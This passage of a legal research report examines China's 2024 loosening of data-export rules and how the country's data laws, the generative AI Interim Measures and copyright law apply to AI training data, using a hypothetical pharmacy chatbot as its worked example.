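The CAC published a draft of looser rules in September 2023. According to Han Kun, the final version took effect on 22 March 2024, the day it was released. It came out on the eve of a forum in Beijing for foreign executives, and Geopolitechs treated the timing as deliberate in *China presented a gift to foreign executives by loosening data export rules* (2024).

The table compares the rules for companies that do not operate critical infrastructure, leaving aside exemptions and important data.

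| Personal information exported | Rules of 2022 | Rules of March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting period | From 1 January of the previous year | From 1 January of the current year |
| Non-sensitive, fewer than 100,000 people | Standard contract or certificate | None of the three procedures |
| Non-sensitive, 100,000 to under 1 million | Security assessment | Standard contract or certificate |
| Non-sensitive, 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |
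| Sensitive, fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certificate | Standard contract or certificate |
| Sensitive, 10,000 or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |
| Any amount, if the company holds data on more than 1 million people | Security assessment | Depends on the amount exported |
| An assessment stays valid for | Two years | Three years |

A company that is not a critical infrastructure operator might send its American parent the names and order histories of 150,000 customers within one year, with no sensitive information included. Under the 2022 rules, it would have needed a security assessment because the data covered more than 100,000 people. After the company wrote its own risk report, the official steps could have taken 57 working days, or more than 11 weeks, and the CAC could have refused.

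Since March 2024 the same company has needed only a certificate or a standard contract with its parent, which it files with the provincial office. If it had sent the data of 60,000 different customers in each of two years, the old rules would have counted 120,000 people and required an assessment. The new rules count each year separately and require no assessment, contract or certificate.

Some data exports are exempt whatever their size. In Hao's translation, *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), these exports include personal information that a company really needs to send abroad to perform a contract with the person concerned, such as a hotel booking. If all 150,000 customers were booking rooms overseas, the company might not even need the standard contract. It would still have to inform them, assess the impact, and get separate consent where the law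 requires it.

The 2024 provisions also help with important data, whose vague definition had troubled companies from the start. An exporter does not have to submit data for assessment as important data unless a ministry or region has told the exporter that the data is important or has publicly classified it as such. Companies must still identify and report important data under the other rules.

No comment by Wu on the assessments or their relaxation has turned up. Cao (2024), in *New data rules boost digital economy*, quotes other Chinese law professors in the state newspaper China Daily. Wang Xixin of Peking University said the rules countered "baseless accusations" from Western countries that China obstructs digital trade. That is hard to reconcile with how far the CAC cut back the assessments, because in doing so it accepted at least part of foreign companies' complaints.

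### Guidance and local lists since 2025

In April 2025 the CAC published answers to common questions about data exports, which Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* translates. According to these answers, the CAC had completed 298 assessments by March 2025. Of these, 44 involved important data, and the CAC refused seven. Companies in those 44 cases had asked to export 509 items of important data, and the CAC approved 325, or 64%.

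So important data can leave China, and fairly often does. But the figures cover only companies that applied, and others may have dropped an export because they expected a refusal. Arnold & Porter's *China Clarifies Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025) notes that the regulator's answers are not legally binding, though they show how it thinks.

Free trade zones can relax the rules further by publishing a "negative list" of the data that still need one of the three procedures. Companies in the zone can export other data in the listed industries without going through any of them. By the time of the guidance, lists covered 17 fields, including cars, medicines and reinsurance. Arnold & Porter understood the CAC to mean that one zone's list applies automatically in the others. But in Geopolitechs' translation, other zones "may adopt" an existing list, which suggests a company should check with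 its own zone first.

The lists also define important data more specifically. In the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* (2025), the car industry's entries largely follow the car rules of 2021 but also include the routes of connected cars used by government bodies. Shanghai's negative list for 2025 covers reinsurance, where important data include insurance claims on facilities that matter to national security. It applies to companies registered anywhere in the city, except critical infrastructure operators.

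The main change found for 2026 is a separate set of measures on certifying exports of personal information, which took effect on 1 January. They give companies like the one with 150,000 customers clearer rules for using certification instead of a standard contract. No change to the 2024 thresholds was found.

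## Do the two laws provide a foundation for governing AI training data?

The two laws provide much of the legal basis for China's rules on *training data*, the text, images and other records that an AI model learns from. They govern when a developer may use people's information and how it must protect the data. Other rules cover copyright and most harmful model behaviour.

No statement has been found in which Wu calls the two laws a foundation for governing AI, so that description is an interpretation of the rules, not his stated view. *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025), a notice from the University of Hong Kong's data protection office, comes close to it by grouping the two laws with the Cybersecurity Law as the three sides of Chinese AI governance.

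### What Wu wrote about AI before the two laws

The only article by Wu on AI found for this report, written with Shi Jiali, dates from 2019, two years before both laws. *数据安全视域下的人工智能风险应对研究* ("Responding to AI risks from the perspective of data security") (Wu and Shi, 2019) describes data as the source from which AI learns and makes decisions. Wu may well have written about AI since, particularly after chatbots became popular.

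The article covers two ways criminals could abuse training data. They could steal people's private information and use it to train a program that writes scam emails tailored to each victim. They could also feed false data into someone else's system so that it learns the wrong thing.

Most of the proposals concern criminal law, which Wu and Shi thought did too little to punish misuse of data other than illegal acquisition. But they also wanted lawmakers to treat sensitive information separately, clarify the rules on consent and spell out security duties for those who handle data. The two 2021 laws did all three, mostly through regulators and fines rather than new crimes. This suggests that Wu would see the laws as useful for AI, though that is an inference from an article written before they were passed.

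Wu and Shi saw some need for a comprehensive AI law but considered it premature. They argued that AI was nowhere near the loss of control people feared, and that lawmakers could deal with most new crimes by amending or reinterpreting the existing criminal code. They limited the article to what they called "weak" AI, the only kind that existed. Their argument depended on the state of the technology in 2019, so it is a poor guide to what Wu thinks of an AI law now.

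### How the AI rules build on the data laws

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other agencies put into force on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Article 1 names the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law among the four laws on which the Measures rest. Article 7 sets conditions for training data. A provider must:

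- use data and base models from lawful sources
- respect other people's intellectual property
- get consent for personal information, or have another ground that the law allows
- take effective steps to make the data more accurate, truthful, objective and diverse.

The AI rules' condition on personal information creates no new legal ground for using it. A developer must still check the Personal Information Protection Law to see whether it needs consent, so any gap in that law is also a gap in the AI rules.

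Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so Article 7 doesn't apply to a hospital that trains a model for its own doctors. Neither of the two data laws has a matching exemption. They still apply where the AI rules don't, which is probably the best reason to call them a foundation.

Later rules add more on security. Article 19 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations requires providers of generative AI to strengthen the security of their training data and to prevent and deal with risks, but it is very general. A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, GB/T 45652-2025, is more detailed. It has separate requirements for pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data, and for fine-tuning, in which developers adapt the model with a smaller, more specialised set. The "T" marks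 the standard as recommended, so departing from it is not automatically illegal.

The amended Cybersecurity Law adds less to the governance of AI training data than its publicity suggests. The legislature passed the amendment on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Linklaters explains that the new Article 20 promotes AI research, the building of training data resources and computing power, and better ethical standards. The article gives these tasks to the state and does not specify which data developers may use.

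### Collecting posts and customer chats

Suppose an online pharmacy in Hangzhou wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions. It copies public posts from a health forum, many of which contain names and diagnoses, and adds its staff's chats with customers.

The pharmacy may not need consent for the posts. Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows handlers to use information that people have made public themselves or that others have lawfully made public. Under Article 27, the use must stay within a "reasonable scope", and the pharmacy must stop if the person clearly refuses. It also needs consent if the use would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests.

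The law does not define "reasonable scope", and the term is hard to apply to training. A woman who asks the forum about her insulin dose wants other patients to read her post, but she probably never considered that a company might train a chatbot on it. Zhang Xinbao (2024), in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究* ("Protecting personal information in training material for generative AI"), would interpret the purpose of publication loosely enough to cover training. This would give developers a workable rule, but it stretches the purpose a long way when the post is about somebody's illness.

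The right to refuse is also weak in practice, because few people know which datasets contain their posts. In *Legal use of publicly available personal data in machine learning*, Wang Wanqing (2026) supports open use of public data but finds that people struggle to control what happens to theirs. Wang proposes that developers disclose their training data once a product is on the market, so that people can object.

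The law does not specify whether the allowance for public information overrides the need for separate consent to use sensitive information, such as health details. It is also unclear how to treat posts about other people. If a man names his mother and describes her cancer, she has not made the information public, and his post may not count as a lawful disclosure. The pharmacy would be safer leaving such posts out.

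If the company copies the posts with automated tools, Article 18 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations requires it to assess the effect on the website and bans it from disrupting the site. The forum's owner could also sue. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* ("Resolving AI disputes, part 2"), warn that mass scraping without permission can amount to unfair competition, for example if the scraper's product largely replaces the original service.

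The customer chats are private, so the allowance for public information doesn't cover them. The pharmacy already holds them lawfully, because it needed them to answer questions and fill orders. But Article 14 requires fresh consent when the purpose changes, and training a chatbot is a different purpose from filling an order. Chats about health require separate consent. Zhang Xinbao agrees that private information still requires consent, although he would relax the limits on purpose and the rules on notice to make this easier for developers.

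Wu and Shi also pointed out in 2019 that companies usually put consent in their terms of service and require users to accept those terms to register. This leaves users no real choice, and Wu and Shi wanted legislation to address it soon. Article 16 of the Personal Information Protection Law now bars a handler from refusing service to people who withhold consent, unless it needs the information to provide the service. The pharmacy can sell a customer cough syrup without training on her chats, so it can't require her to agree to the training first.

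In technical guidance issued in February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee also expects AI services to let users turn off training on what they type, and suggests that the setting be reachable within four clicks. If training is on by default, it is doubtful that users who leave it on have consented, because the law requires consent to be voluntary and explicit.

Services that imitate a companion have their own rules. According to the University of Cologne's law blog, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on 10 April 2026 for services offering sustained emotional interaction. A December 2025 draft would have required these services to get separate consent before training on users' conversations. A pharmacy's chatbot would probably fall outside these measures, even if some customers confide in it.

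### Cleaning and labelling

Cleaning means removing duplicates, errors and material the pharmacy shouldn't use. Under Article 24 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations, if automated collection unavoidably picks up personal information that is unnecessary or was collected without the required consent, the company must delete or anonymise it. If that is technically too hard, the company may only store the information and keep it secure, so it can't use it for training.

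Removing names is rarely enough to anonymise a forum post. Anyone could search for a sentence from the post and find the original with the author's name, in which case the post would still be personal information. A post about a rare disease may identify its author even without a name, and nobody has set a clear test for when free text is anonymous. Even properly anonymised health records might count as important data if there are enough of them.

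The pharmacy must also check how cleaning changes the mix of its data. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires effective steps to prevent discrimination on grounds including ethnicity, sex, age and health when choosing training data. A filter that deletes every post mentioning HIV might protect privacy but leave the chatbot useless to patients with HIV. The rules require both protecting privacy and preventing discrimination, but don't explain how to balance them.

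Labellers mark examples to show the model what a good answer looks like. Article 8 of the Measures requires clear labelling rules, training for the labellers and spot checks of their work. If the pharmacy hires an outside firm, the two must agree on what the labellers may do with the chats and for how long, and the pharmacy must supervise them. If the firm's staff open the files from abroad, the export rules apply too.

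Labels can also create new information. Suppose a labeller marks a pharmacy customer's chat "probably depressed" when the customer never mentioned depression. The label is a guess about an identifiable person's health, so the pharmacy should treat it as sensitive. It's harder to tell whether the customer's original consent covers it.

### Fine-tuning, and what happens when a customer objects

The pharmacy then fine-tunes an existing model on the cleaned posts and chats. The national standard has a chapter on data for this stage, and the Measures make the provider responsible as a personal information handler. The pharmacy should also have carried out an impact assessment before handling the health details.

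The hardest case is a customer who withdraws her consent after the model has been trained. Article 15 lets her do this but leaves earlier handling of her information valid. Article 47 then requires the pharmacy to delete her information or, if deletion is technically too hard, to stop everything except storing and securing it. The pharmacy can easily remove her chats from the dataset, but models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. The law does not settle whether a trained model contains her information, or whether the pharmacy has to retrain it. Retraining after each withdrawal would be very expensive, but leaving the model unchanged would not remove any of her information that the model contains.

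Wu and Shi noted the same conflict in European law, citing a report which found that the right to erasure is hard to reconcile with machine learning's need for large amounts of data. Zhang Xinbao accepts that technical limits will restrict people's rights. Article 69 presumes that a handler is at fault unless it can prove otherwise, and Zhang would let a company defend itself in a compensation claim by showing that it had met the regulator's requirements. This defence seems fair where the requirements are specific, but much less so where they are as vague as "reasonable scope".

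### Copyright and what the model does

Even if every customer and forum member consented to the use of their personal information, the pharmacy could still infringe copyright, because consent under the Personal Information Protection Law does not license anyone to copy a long, original post. Ye and colleagues think courts are quite likely to treat loading and storing protected works for training as infringing the right of reproduction. Long, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Intellectual Property 2026* that China has no clear general exception for text and data mining, so developers cannot assume that training is exempt.

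In *On Fair Use of Training Data for Large Language Models*, Li Mingxuan (2025) argues for such an exemption, though it concerns a somewhat different right. As the law gives stronger protection to property interests in data, developers face too many owners to negotiate with them all. Li would therefore allow training as fair use, arguing that it generally does not harm the owners' market. That may not hold in the pharmacy example, where a chatbot that answers health questions could draw readers away from the forum that supplied its answers.

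Chinese officials have not yet settled how copyright applies to AI training data. MLex's *China's latest copyright strategy calls for rules on training data, generative AI* (September 2026) reported that the top copyright regulator had made rules on training data and generative AI a priority in its new five-year plan, and that the country's highest court had left the issues unresolved.

The data laws also do little to prevent harmful behaviour by AI systems. A chatbot trained on lawful, secure and accurate data can still recommend a dangerous dose. The Personal Information Protection Law has some relevant provisions, such as its rules on automated decisions, but they don't cover bad medical advice in general. The Interim Measures ban some output, mainly content that threatens the state, spreads hatred or is false and harmful. Anyone injured by the advice would have to rely mostly on general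 liability law.

### Do the data rules starve developers?

Some scholars worry more about strictness than about gaps. Lin (2025), in *Study on constraints and policy responses*, finds that China produces too little training data, and that the data is low in quality and scattered across many holders. Lin blames the commercial environment, regulation and the poor use of public data. Lin's proposed remedies include an intellectual property exemption, more detailed rules on personal information, a national platform for public data and a regulatory approach Lin calls "lenient entry, strict exit" (宽进严出).

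Under that approach, the pharmacy could take in posts fairly freely but would face strict controls on what the chatbot produces. One advantage is that testing a model's answers is often easier than checking millions of posts. But a leak would still expose the people in the dataset, and output filters can miss things. For health data, much of the burden of strict rules on what enters the dataset seems justified.

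The shortage also has causes that no change in data law would remove. Wang and Zhi (2024), in *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用* ("Building high-quality AI datasets and developing data resources"), cite research finding that 59.8% of website content worldwide is in English and 1.3% is in Chinese. Chinese makes up 4.8% of Common Crawl, a widely used collection of web pages. The government also sees a bottleneck in data for robots and other systems that work in the physical world, according to a draft policy on industrial datasets that CSET translated in *Implementation Plan for the Initiative* (2026). Much of that data comes from machines and is not about any particular person, so privacy law can explain only a little of the shortage.

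Angela Zhang (2024), a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, doubts that the rules are strict. She argues that China's AI rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal support for growth, which may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European rivals. Lin and Zhang could both be right, because a law can be strict on paper but leniently enforced. A cautious company would then avoid data that a bolder competitor uses. On this evidence, regulation probably adds to the data shortage, but the claim that it starves developers of data goes too far.

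### Would a separate AI law help?

Many Chinese scholars want a dedicated statute. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rethinking the purpose of AI legislation around trust"), argues that AI rules scattered across different laws leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. The pharmacy's dataset supports the point about gaps. The company's lawyers would have to consult at least two data laws, as well as the Interim Measures, copyright law and competition law, and would still not know whether to retrain the model.

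The 2024 scholars' draft *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang and Yang, in translation) would allow developers to train on copyrighted material in most cases and set out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. Those are two of the main matters the data laws leave open.

Scholars who agree that China should have an AI law still disagree about what it should contain. In a collection of short papers by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), the editors call legislation the mainstream academic view but note that scholars still dispute its aims, structure and rules. *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation", 2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, opposes building the law around a list of risks, because AI systems differ so much in their abilities and uses.

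The government has moved slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). In May 2026 it said it was working on "comprehensive legislation", Phoebe Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post article *Surge in AI-related court cases* (2026). By then, a growing number of AI court cases had added to the calls for clearer law. The Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on AI in September, which China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026) discusses, but courts can only interpret existing law.

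No comprehensive Chinese AI statute or official draft of one has turned up as of early December 2026. In November, experts at a cyberspace forum in Wuzhen were still urging countries to strengthen their legal frameworks for AI, according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026).
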